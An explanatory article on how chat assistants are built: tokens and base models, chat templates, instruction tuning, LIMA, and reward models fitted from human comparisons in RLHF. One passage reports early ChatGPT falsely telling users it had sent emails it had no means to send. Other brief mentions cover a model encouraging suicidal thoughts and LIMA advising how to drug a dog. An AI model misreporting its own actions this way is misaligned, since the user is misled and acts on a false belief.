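# Training chat assistants from human preferences, and how the chat interface shapes what users believe about them

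## What a language model does before and after it becomes a chat assistant

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that reply to typed messages in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that computes which piece of text is likely to come next. Companies first train the model on an enormous body of text, after which it can continue documents. They then train it on example answers, and on people's judgements about which of several answers is better, until it replies to questions as a helpful assistant would. The best-known method for training on those judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. The public uses the assistant through a chat window, which presents its output as the words of a second speaker, and users form views about what that speaker knows and how far they can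 rely on it.

### Tokens and the base model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, each with a number in a fixed list. OpenAI's documentation for its open gpt-oss models includes a sequence of numbers that matches the sentence "2 + 2 = 4.", with 17 for the digit 2, 659 for the plus sign, 314 for the equals sign, 19 for the digit 4, 13 for the full stop and 220 for a space on its own.

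Given some tokens, the model assigns every token in its list a probability of coming next. Software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This goes on until the draw yields a stop token, a special token that marks the end, as *Ask ChatGPT* (2025), a guide for chatbot users, explains. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

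p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In pretraining, the first and longest round of training, developers run the model over real text and adjust its weights (the numbers inside the network) to give a higher probability to the token that came next. RLHF Book's *Lecture 1*, by the researcher Nathan Lambert, puts the usual amount of text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, and a trillion tokens take up three to five terabytes. The resulting model is called a base model.

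The scoring rule penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token, so the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each token actually comes next. Suppose a phrase continues with "hot" in 70 percent of texts and with "cold" in the rest. A model that gives "hot" a probability of 0.7 has an average penalty of 0.61 (in natural logarithms), while one that gives it 0.99 has an average penalty of 1.39, because the penalty for each "cold" is so large. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this is why base models end up "very calibrated" (*John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*). But the probabilities reflect what people write, so a popular error gets a high probability too.

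A base model can look as if it was built to answer questions when the answer is the natural continuation of the text. In Lambert's lecture, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the words "The president of the United States in 2006 was". It completes the sentence with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida in 2006 and a senator from Arizona.

Base models handle requests less well. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explained that GPT-3, the base model the company was then selling access to, had learned to predict the next word of internet text, while customers wanted it to do tasks. Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3 produced "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." and continued with similar lines about relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI,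 said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was guessing at the pattern of a random webpage. On a webpage, a request like this may well appear in a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give more examples of this behavior in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. GPT-3 wrote three more requests for stories when given a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog. When given a question about the purpose of a variable in a piece of code, it listed four multiple-choice options without selecting one. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior but did not handpick the outputs, and they note that GPT-3 answers the code question about half the time.

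Early users therefore worked on the prompt, the text that they gave the model to continue. As Schulman told Patel, a base model does autocomplete, so "you had to set up a very good prompt with some examples". A user might write out two or three questions with their answers, then the real question, then "A:", so that the most likely continuation was an answer. Writing a good prompt took skill. Two of the researchers on the 2022 paper, Ryan Lowe and Diogo Almeida, held a contest in which each spent an hour with GPT-3 looking for the best text to put before an instruction. Ouyang and colleagues then compared GPT-3 with InstructGPT, which they had trained to follow instructions. Their paid raters preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 percent of the time, and still preferred it 71 percent of the time when GPT-3 had examples in its prompt.

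### One question, as bare text and as chat

Slides from a 2026 course at the University of Washington show a base model answering "Q: What is 2+2? A:" with "Four." It then added that the number becomes 0 when you differentiate it, and continued with a passage in Chinese about how fast one would have to travel to catch up with light. After further training, the model answered the same question with "2 + 2 equals 4." and stopped. Both answers were correct, but the base model kept writing because a quiz question on a webpage is seldom the last thing on the page.

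An assistant receives the question inside a chat template, a text format that marks which words come from the system, the user and the assistant. In OpenAI's format for gpt-oss, the system and user messages each consist of an opening marker, the word "system" or "user", a dividing marker, the content and an end-of-turn marker. The system message comes first. It identifies the model as ChatGPT, gives the current date and the month in which its training data end, and sets how much reasoning it should do. The user message follows, with "What is 2 + 2?" as its content. The text ends with another opening marker and the word "assistant".

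The model continues the text, which already contains the heading of an assistant's message, so the most likely continuation is an assistant's message. A gpt-oss model first writes a working note under the label "analysis", saying that the question is simple arithmetic. It then opens a message with the label "final", writes "2 + 2 = 4." and produces a marker that causes the software to stop generating text. The developer's software should show the user only the final message.

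When the user then types "What about 9 / 2?", the software builds a longer text from the first question, the first answer, the new question and another assistant heading, and runs the model on all of it. It leaves out the old working note and replaces the stop marker with an ordinary end-of-turn marker. The model's weights have not changed since the first question. The model can take the earlier sum into account because that sum is in the text. The conversation is a single document that grows with every message, and the interface splits it up to display it as two speakers.

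Markers differ between models. ChatML, which PyTorch's *ChatMLTemplate* describes as the markup of OpenAI's chat models, uses one marker followed by the speaker's role to open a turn, and another marker to close it. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts many open models, compares two assistants built on the same Mistral base model. One uses instruction marks around the user's words and the other uses a marker for each role, and either would do drastically worse with the other's format. The guide also warns developers that if they forget to end the prompt with the heading that opens the assistant's turn, the model may continue the user's message.

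In a chat window, a model appears only as the assistant, but developers can deliberately have it write the user's messages too. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026), researchers gave two Mistral models the start of a real conversation, in which someone greets a chatbot and asks who it is, and had them write that person's next message. The base model wrote "What can you teach me?" The version tuned as an assistant wrote "Nice to meet you, Assistant. What can you do?" Both messages are passable, although the real person had asked about a piece of software.

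How much a template matters depends on what went into pretraining. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several base models 500 mathematics questions without a template and used another model to judge whether each output answered the question or just continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. A template that presented the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant made the DeepSeek and Llama models answer more often. The Qwen2.5 base models, however, answered every question without a template, and adding that same template lowered the average score of one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on five mathematics benchmarks from 38.2 to 0.0. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers had included questions joined to their answers in the pretraining data. Some later base models therefore behave differently from GPT-3, which tended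 to follow a request with more requests.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights, and it takes much less computation than pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work at a quadrillion operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and its reinforcement learning took 60.

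In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model is trained on prompts paired with answers and learns to produce answers like them. An answer that a person writes for this purpose is called a demonstration. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, except that developers normally score the model only on the assistant's tokens and use the user's words as context (*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, 2026).

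In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces its own answers, so it needs no written answer to copy. A scoring procedure gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make answers with high rewards more probable. Developers look for the policy π that maximises E[R(q, o)], the average reward R over prompts q and the answers o that π produces. A short program can check the answer to a mathematics problem and set the reward, but no such program exists for judging how well an answer explains the moon landing to a child. In RLHF, the reward comes from a separate reward model, which developers have trained on people's comparisons of answers.

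After this training, the model still predicts tokens, but it now heavily favours what one character, the Assistant, would say. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) treats the Assistant as a persona that post-training has made the default, and it documents a conversation in which a model drifted out of that persona and encouraged suicidal thoughts. The training also affects how the model predicts the user's text. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, researchers had models predict which result of a coin flip a user was about to type, where one side stood for a harmless task and the other for a harmful one. The models gave the harmless side better than even odds, although fine-tuning had scored only the assistant's words. Further fine-tuning on bad behaviour in the assistant's turns weakened this tendency or, in some cases, reversed it.

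### What the model can do and what the user believes

People can easily confuse four things: what a model can do, what it does by default, what the interface lets a user ask of it, and what the user believes it can do.

GPT-3 could explain a piece of code but by default did so only about half the time, so a silly continuation from a base model does not show that the model lacks an ability. OpenAI said its fine-tuning "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts. It argued that fine-tuning used less than 2 percent of the computing and data of pretraining, too little to teach the model much that was new. This evidence is indirect, but it is consistent with the gains that users got from better prompts alone.

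The interface also affects what a model can do and what users see. A gpt-oss model can write a request for the weather in Tokyo, but the request leads to a forecast only if a developer has listed a weather function in the instructions and connected a service that runs it. Developers can also write the first few characters of the assistant's reply, such as an opening bracket, to force the rest into a data format, as Hugging Face describes. An ordinary chat window doesn't let users do this, and it shows the chosen words without their probabilities.

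Schulman told Patel that early versions of ChatGPT would claim to have sent emails when they had no means of sending them. If a woman asked such a version to email her dentist and cancel Tuesday's appointment, it might reply that the email was on its way. The model could write the email, but the interface did not connect it to a mail server. Its default was to respond as a helpful assistant and report success, so the woman would believe that she had cancelled the appointment. Schulman recalled that about 30 training examples in which the assistant explained what it could not do were enough to correct this, even for abilities that the examples had not covered. The training changed the model's default response without changing the interface.

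Her trust is her belief that she can depend on the reply, and she relies on it when she acts on it by not ringing the dentist. People can do one without the other. Someone who doubts the reply but has no time to check relies on it without much trust, and a cautious person may trust it and ring anyway.

Calibration is how closely confidence matches the rate of being right. If a user feels 95 percent sure of a set of replies and only 60 percent of them are true, her confidence is badly calibrated. The same test applies to the confidence a model expresses in its wording. Even if a base model assigns well-calibrated probabilities to the next token, the confidence expressed in an assistant's sentences may not be well calibrated.

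Anthropomorphism is attributing human traits or mental states to something that is not human. The woman may picture a secretary, who would normally say an email was sent because they remember pressing "send", and who would admit it if the message bounced. The model wrote "of course I sent that email" because it was a likely next line in a text where someone had asked an assistant for a favour.

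## Instruction tuning: learning from tasks and written answers

Before developers trained assistants on people's judgements of answers, they fine-tuned models on tasks that already had answers. Researchers had spent years building public datasets to test language software, such as translated sentences, passages with questions about them, and film reviews marked as positive or negative. In 2021 two teams each rewrote dozens of these datasets as instructions and fine-tuned a model on them together, a method called instruction tuning.

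### Datasets rewritten as instructions

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters by task type. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that put the task into words. For example, an entry containing only "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." became a request to translate the English sentence into French, with the French sentence as the answer. Up to three of the ten templates reversed the task, so a dataset of film reviews also produced requests to write a review. The team then fine-tuned a Google base model with 137 billion weights on the mixture and called the result FLAN.

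The researchers tested whether FLAN could follow instructions for tasks it had not been trained on by keeping whole clusters of similar tasks out of training. To test natural language inference, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, they trained a model without any inference datasets, and also without paraphrase datasets because paraphrase is too similar. They then gave it inference questions with no worked examples in the prompt, a set-up called zero-shot. Using the best template for each dataset, FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. On 10 of them, it also beat GPT-3 with worked examples.

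When Wei and colleagues trained the model on inputs and outputs without instructions, it did much worse on new tasks, so the gain did not come only from practising many tasks. Adding more task clusters generally helped too. But tuning harmed models with 8 billion weights or fewer on unseen tasks, perhaps because the training tasks used up all their capacity. FLAN also gained little on tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence, because a base model already does that without instructions. It beat its own base model on three of seven such datasets.

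*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) applied much the same method to T0, a model with 11 billion weights. The team put out an open call for prompts, and 36 contributors helped build a collection of 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. Contributors could write in whatever style they liked. For the task of judging whether two questions mean the same thing, one wrote as a Quora administrator asking whether he could merge two posts. The team held out four types of task from training, and T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 datasets in those types, although GPT-3 was about 16 times larger.

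Varied prompts also made T0 less sensitive to wording, which was a weakness of base models. Sanh and colleagues tested GPT-3 on one inference dataset with ten prompts, and with nine of them it scored roughly at chance. They also found that tuning helped a model with only 3 billion weights, which conflicts with FLAN's result for small models. They suspected that their more varied prompts or their model's different pretraining explained the difference, but they did not test this. The scores are now dated, since the GPT-3 that both teams beat is a base model from 2020.

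### Answers written for real requests

Most of these public tasks have short answers that a program can mark. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors sort a set of prompts from OpenAI's customers by purpose, and about 57 percent were for writing new text or brainstorming. Only about 18 percent were for classification or question answering, which make up most of the public datasets. One of their illustrative prompts is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, which has no single right answer that a dataset could supply.

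So OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, chosen with a screening test, to write answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3, presumably because it handled them badly, so the contractors wrote the first prompts themselves. OpenAI trained an early model on their answers and put it on a test site, with a notice that OpenAI might use the data for training. Customers then sent the model real instructions, and OpenAI took up to 200 from each user.

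The contractors had to infer what each customer wanted and skip any prompt that was too unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a contractor may misread the user's intent. Still, the requests were much closer to real use than the public tasks, and OpenAI's raters later preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 tuned on the FLAN and T0 data.

### What imitation leaves out

FLAN, T0 and the model trained on OpenAI's demonstrations all learned by imitation. Training adjusts the weights θ to reduce this sum:

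L(θ) = −Σᵢ Σₜ log p_θ(yᵢ,ₜ | xᵢ, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is a prompt and yᵢ,ₜ is the t-th token of the answer someone wrote for it. The formula has no term for the quality of the written answer, the answer the model would have generated, or what the model has learned.

Because the formula has no term for quality, a token in a careless answer counts as much as a token in an excellent one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned one small model on 2,000 answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and another on 2,000 answers that they had filtered for quality and style. ChatGPT graded the second model's replies half a point higher on a six-point scale. Developers can repair much of this problem by choosing their demonstrations well. But the filter relied partly on users' votes, so the training data already reflected people's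 preferences.

The sum is also a poor guide to how good the model's answers are. Ouyang and colleagues found that after one pass through the demonstrations, their models began to get worse at predicting demonstrations they had not trained on, but raters liked the models better after further passes. Zhou and colleagues saw the same thing and chose the best version of their model by hand.

The model also gets no feedback on its own answers. During training it predicts each token from words that a person wrote, so the text it predicts from never includes its own mistakes. In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023) uses learning theory to argue that this is a weakness. If a teacher shows only correct examples and leaves out an important one, the pupil may settle on a wrong rule that fits all the others. The pupil can discover the error by trying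 an answer and being told it is wrong. Goldberg is less convinced by the complaint that imitation penalises a good answer for being worded differently, because fine-tuning on demonstrations works well in practice.

OLMo 3, an open model, allows a rough test of negative feedback because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) asked each copy for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia. Wikipedia supported 31 percent of the claims after supervised fine-tuning, 46 percent after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 52 percent after reinforcement learning with answers that a program can check. Refusals rose from 9 to 229. Negative feedback may not account for all of this large gain, because the later stages also brought in new data. On a broader test covering 500 people,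 places and other subjects, the share of supported claims hardly changed. Becker and colleagues also reached 47 percent on the biographies with fine-tuning alone, by changing which facts the demonstrations contained.

### One question, two models

That result bears on an objection to imitation that Schulman set out in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, his example was a training question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film. The demonstration gives the correct answer, "Solo".

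Suppose this film appeared many times in a base model's pretraining data, and the model gives "Solo" a probability of 0.9. The penalty for that token is only 0.11, and training nudges the model towards something it would probably have written anyway. This reinforces stating a fact the model can recall.

Suppose a smaller model's earlier training data didn't mention the film. The model gives "Solo" a probability of 0.02 and spreads the rest over other titles that would suit a Star Wars film. The penalty is 3.91, so training adjusts the model much more strongly. The model may memorise this title, which does no harm and little good. Or it may become more likely to produce a plausible title whenever someone asks for one, so that it makes up a title when a user asks about another film missing from its training data.

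The contractor who wrote "Solo" made no mistake. The best demonstration for the smaller model would have been "I don't know", but that would have trained the larger model not to answer even though it had learned the fact. She can't see what either model has learned. The same problem arises when developers train a small model to copy a larger one's answers, as many did in 2023.

Goldberg concludes that training a model to answer truthfully from memory requires reinforcement learning, because it can penalize wrong guesses. He suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. With rewards of 1, 0 and −3, an answer with probability p of being correct earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining only when p is above 0.75. He admits that this scheme is hard to get right. If a model never abstains, there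 are also no abstentions to reward, so developers would need to start with some demonstrations of "I don't know".

One unconvinced reader of Goldberg's post pointed to a chart by Ouyang and colleagues in which the models trained only on demonstrations made things up less often than the base models or the models trained with RLHF. Another replied that the advantage over RLHF was small and held only for the largest model. The chart covers tasks such as summarising, where making things up means adding information that isn't in the supplied text. It doesn't test recall from memory, which is what Goldberg was writing about.

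Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it can add facts the model lacked. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) varied how many of the training questions had answers that were new to the model. The model eventually learned the new facts, but far more slowly than it learned examples that agreed with what it knew. Its tendency to give false answers rose in proportion to the number of new facts it learned.

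Becker and colleagues repeated the test on ordinary requests and answers written by volunteers. They split each answer into single claims and had a helper model write five questions about each claim. The base model, Qwen 3 4B, answered every question twice. A claim counted as known if answers to at least two questions supported it and answers to no more than two contradicted it. About a fifth of the factual claims did not meet this standard, so the problem also occurs outside trick questions about films.

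They then trained three models on the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals for each model, and varied only which factual claims they kept in the answers.

| Share of factual claims the base model knew | Biographies refused, of 500 | Claims supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first refused often. This is probably because its training data paired answers with things the model knew and refusals with things it did not, which gave it a pattern to learn. The other two datasets included confident answers about things the model did not know. Results for those two differed little, which suggests that a moderate clean-up of the data may achieve nothing. The first model's caution also meant that it gave fewer correct facts in total, 2,679 against 4,268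 for the second. The experiment used one small model and one dataset, and the average number of claims per answer differed somewhat between the training sets.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises work by Kang and colleagues, who found that a tuned model answers unfamiliar questions the way its training data answered unfamiliar questions. That fits Schulman's account. Kaplan and colleagues, whom Becker and colleagues cite, instead blame interference, in which new facts disturb old ones stored in the same weights. Both could be happening. The jump in refusals is easier to explain as a learned habit, since damage to old facts would not by itself make a model less willing to admit ignorance.

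### LIMA and the claim that tuning teaches style

Zhou and colleagues proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough for tuning.

Researchers made LIMA, short for "less is more for alignment", by fine-tuning LLaMa, Meta's base model with 65 billion weights, on exactly 1,000 requests paired with written answers. They used no human comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 400 of the examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a collection of instruction-tuning tasks, and wrote the other 200 themselves. The requests varied widely, but all the answers read like those of a helpful assistant.

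Paid raters then compared LIMA with other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal or better in 43 percent of cases against GPT-4, 58 percent against Google's Bard and 65 percent against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. LIMA also beat a version of the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples from the Alpaca dataset. In separate trials on a smaller model, the team increased the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold, but the answers did not improve.

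The dialogue test is more persuasive evidence for the hypothesis than the win rates.

LIMA's 1,000 training examples included no conversations, and in 6 of 10 live chats the model stopped following the user's request within three exchanges. The team added 30 example dialogues and retrained from the base model. Failures fell from 15 of 42 replies to 1 of 46. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model to converse from nothing, so the base model must already have had most of that ability.

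The win rates are weaker evidence than they seem. The 43 percent includes ties, so raters preferred GPT-4 in 57 percent of cases. DaVinci003 had a different base model, so LIMA's win over it is little evidence about RLHF. Raters chose the answer they liked better, which rewards politeness more reliably than accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also disclose that the people who wrote the training prompts had been in close contact with those who wrote most of the test prompts. They warn that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often lead to a weak answer. When asked what to put in the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it.

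Other critics objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving as the set of examples grows well beyond a small one, and that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "format" precisely. Later work has tried to separate knowledge from format. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment that gave base models only the shallow, style-level part of what tuning had changed. This was enough to make their answers safe and free of abuse, but the models still did worse than fully tuned ones on school mathematics and on questions that invite popular misconceptions, so tuning had changed more than style.

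*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) replaces the hypothesis's vague terms with a measure of how long a program must be, given the model, to reach a certain score on a task. With the base versions of two open models, SmolLM3 and OLMo 3, strong scores were possible but could require long programs. After further training, much shorter programs reached the same scores. On this reading, the abilities do come from pretraining, but making them easy to reach is too substantial a change to call superficial.

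Becker and colleagues also found evidence against the idea that a small set is enough. They fine-tuned the same base model on 3,468 conversation openings and, separately, on the much larger Tülu 3 collection. The model trained on the smaller set followed exact instructions on 57.5 percent of prompts, compared with 71.7 percent for the one trained on the larger set and 86 percent for Qwen's official assistant, which had further stages of training. Scores on a test of popular misconceptions differed much less, at 54.4 percent with the smaller set, 54.9 percent with the larger set and 58.2 percent for Qwen's assistant.

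## Turning human comparisons into a reward

RLHF uses a reward model because a policy produces more answers during training than people could read. Raters judge a limited number of answers, and the reward model fitted to those judgements scores the rest.

### Comparing, scoring and writing

Developers usually ask raters which of two answers is better rather than asking them to write an ideal answer, which takes more time and skill. Someone who can't write a good short story can still tell which of two is better. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) add, in their statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that for qualities such as tone and safety there is seldom a single correct answer that a model could imitate.

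People use a 100-point scale differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable, even though a score seems to hold more information than a choice between two answers. One rater might give 80 to any acceptable answer, while another reserves it for excellent ones. *PEBS* (2026) warns that simply pooling such scores fits the reward model to an average rater who matches none of the real ones. Asking the same raters which of two answers is better removes the difference between their scales.

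### Backflips and Reddit posts

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The robot moved randomly at first. From time to time, the software showed a person two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long. The person chose the clip that looked more like a backflip, called the two equal or declined to compare them. A neural network learned to assign rewards that would explain these choices, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm changed the robot's behaviour to earn more of the predicted reward. The person then compared clips of the new behaviour.

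After about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could flip, land upright and repeat. By then it had gone through about 70 hours of simulated movement, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), so scoring all of it by hand would have been impractical. The researchers also spent two hours writing their own reward formula, which produced a less elegant backflip.

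The researchers gave the feedback and judged the result themselves, so the backflip is more an illustration than a test. Better evidence comes from tasks that already had a programmed score, which they hid from the learning system. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true score. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were less consistent. In Qbert, the system never learned to beat the first level from human feedback, perhaps because such short clips of the game are confusing.

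Christiano and colleagues say that, in their experience, people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. They did test how well a network learns from each kind of data, using a program in place of the person. Comparisons worked much better on the robotics tasks, where the size of the rewards varied a lot. On the Atari games, neither was consistently better.

Applying the method to text brought a new difficulty. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), raters judging summaries preferred sentences copied whole from the source, because OpenAI had asked them only to ensure accuracy. The model therefore learned to copy, which matched the raters' preferences but was not what the researchers wanted.

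Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked much more closely with their raters. They used 123,169 Reddit posts whose writers had added a short summary, and first fine-tuned a model to imitate those summaries. Raters then compared pairs of summaries of the same post, some from versions of the model and some from the original writers. They collected 64,832 comparisons, fitted a reward model to them, and trained the summarization model to score well on it.

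Raters preferred the resulting summaries to the original ones 61 percent of the time when the model had 1.3 billion weights. For a model about ten times larger that had learned only by imitation, the figure was 43 percent. Some of the gain came from length, because raters tended to prefer longer summaries and the models trained on human comparisons wrote longer ones. Correcting for length lowered those models' scores by about five percentage points, but raters still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-weight version about 65 percent of the time.

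The experiment doesn't show whether comparisons are a better use of raters' time than demonstrations. Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours, and Stiennon and colleagues could not also have people write an equivalent amount of high-quality summaries. The imitation models were trained instead on whatever summaries Reddit users had added to their own posts.

### From choices to scores

To build a reward model, developers take a language model and replace its last layer, which gives a probability for each token, with one that gives a single number. This number is the score r(x, y) of answer y to prompt x. A formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, now called the Bradley–Terry model, connects the scores to people's choices. For two answers A and B to the same prompt:

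P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The logistic function σ turns any difference between the scores into a probability. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other.

Training adjusts the reward model's weights θ to reduce the average penalty over all comparisons, where y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l the one they rejected:

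L(θ) = −average of log σ(r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l))

This is the same kind of penalty as in pretraining, but the model is now predicting a person's choice instead of the next token.

| Gap r(A) − r(B) | Predicted chance that a rater chooses A | Penalty if the rater chose A | Penalty if the rater chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

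If the model scores response A 2 points higher than B but the rater chose B, the large penalty moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order. If the rater chose A, the penalty is small and the scores change little.

A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer from the difference between the answers' scores. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting their reward model's scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero.

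Raters also ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which produced more comparisons per prompt. A rater who ranks four answers in the order A, B, C, D has made six comparisons: A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D and C over D. In general, K answers give K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so nine answers give 36.

The six comparisons are not independent, because a rater who misreads B may get three of them wrong. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model started memorising its training data within a single pass. They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt together in a single training step, which also saved computation because the model had to process each answer only once.

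### One score, one order

The formula assumes that a single number can stand for everything a rater cares about in an answer. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's conversations with language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma". The person preferred another model's answer, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. They may have liked the correct name, the caution or the fuller reply. The reward model represents the choice only as a difference between two scores, so it can learn to favour any of these features.

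A reward model trained on enough varied comparisons should learn which features matter, but the evidence is mixed. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) tested reward models on six tasks, each for a different dimension of preference, and found that they often struggle to capture several dimensions.

A single score also forces answers into one order. If A beats B 73 percent of the time and B beats C 73 percent of the time, the two score gaps of 1 add up to 2, so A must beat C 88 percent of the time. Single scores therefore cannot represent preferences that run in a circle. For example, a rater might choose A over B for its clarity, B over C for its detail, and C over A for its tone. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the theory, explains that such circles can arise when different qualities decide different comparisons.

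Majority preferences can form a circle even if every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The reward model fits these preferences best by giving all three answers the same score. It then predicts an even split on every pair, although the raters divide two to one each time.

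If three raters each rank three answers at random, the majority preferences form a circle in 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 percent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that the chance of at least one circle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. A language model can give an enormous number of answers to any prompt, so circles probably exist for many prompts. But the proof relies on simple assumptions about how raters' rankings are distributed, and a circle among mediocre answers does little harm if one answer beats them all. Developers who collect only one comparison per prompt would never see a circle in their data.

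A single chooser may also have several orders of preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studied language models' own choices and treated apparent cycles in them as a mixture of several orders, each internally consistent. This may not describe human raters.

### When 60 percent prefer A

The Bradley–Terry model allows for disagreement, but treats it as random variation around a ranking that all raters share. When the scores of two responses differ by 1, for example, the model predicts that raters will choose the lower-scoring one 27 percent of the time.

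Suppose 100 raters each compare A and B once, and 60 choose A. With d for the gap, the average penalty is

−0.6 log σ(d) − 0.4 log σ(−d)

which is smallest when σ(d) = 0.6. The reward model therefore learns a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

All 100 raters might slightly prefer A, each choosing it six times out of ten. Or 60 might always choose A and 40 always choose B, because the question is about religion and the answers take different sides. Both cases give the same votes and the same reward gap of 0.41, and asking a million people once each would not distinguish between them.

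The two cases call for different assistants. Giving everyone A does little harm if everyone slightly prefers it. But if the raters are two groups with firm preferences, 40 percent of people get an answer they reject every time, and this can't be detected from the reward.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise comparisons cannot identify the different types of rater behind the data. Identifying them requires rankings of at least three answers, which record several choices by the same person together. Ouyang and colleagues collected such rankings, but their loss splits them into pairs and fits one set of scores for all raters.

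Statisticians have several ways to model raters who differ, and most of the simpler ones deal with carelessness. Christiano and colleagues assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. The predicted chance of any choice then never falls below 5 percent, so a single slip cannot cause a huge penalty. *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) gives each rater their own probability of following the Bradley–Terry model and has them choose at random the rest of the time. Others multiply the gap by a reliability β_j for each rater j:

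P(rater j chooses A) = σ(β_j · (r(A) − r(B)))

A rater with a high β_j nearly always chooses the answer with the higher score, while one with a β_j of zero chooses at random. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes models of this kind, which produce better overall scores by giving less weight to inconsistent raters. Liu and colleagues object that one number per rater is too crude, since a rater may be much more reliable on some kinds of prompt than on others.

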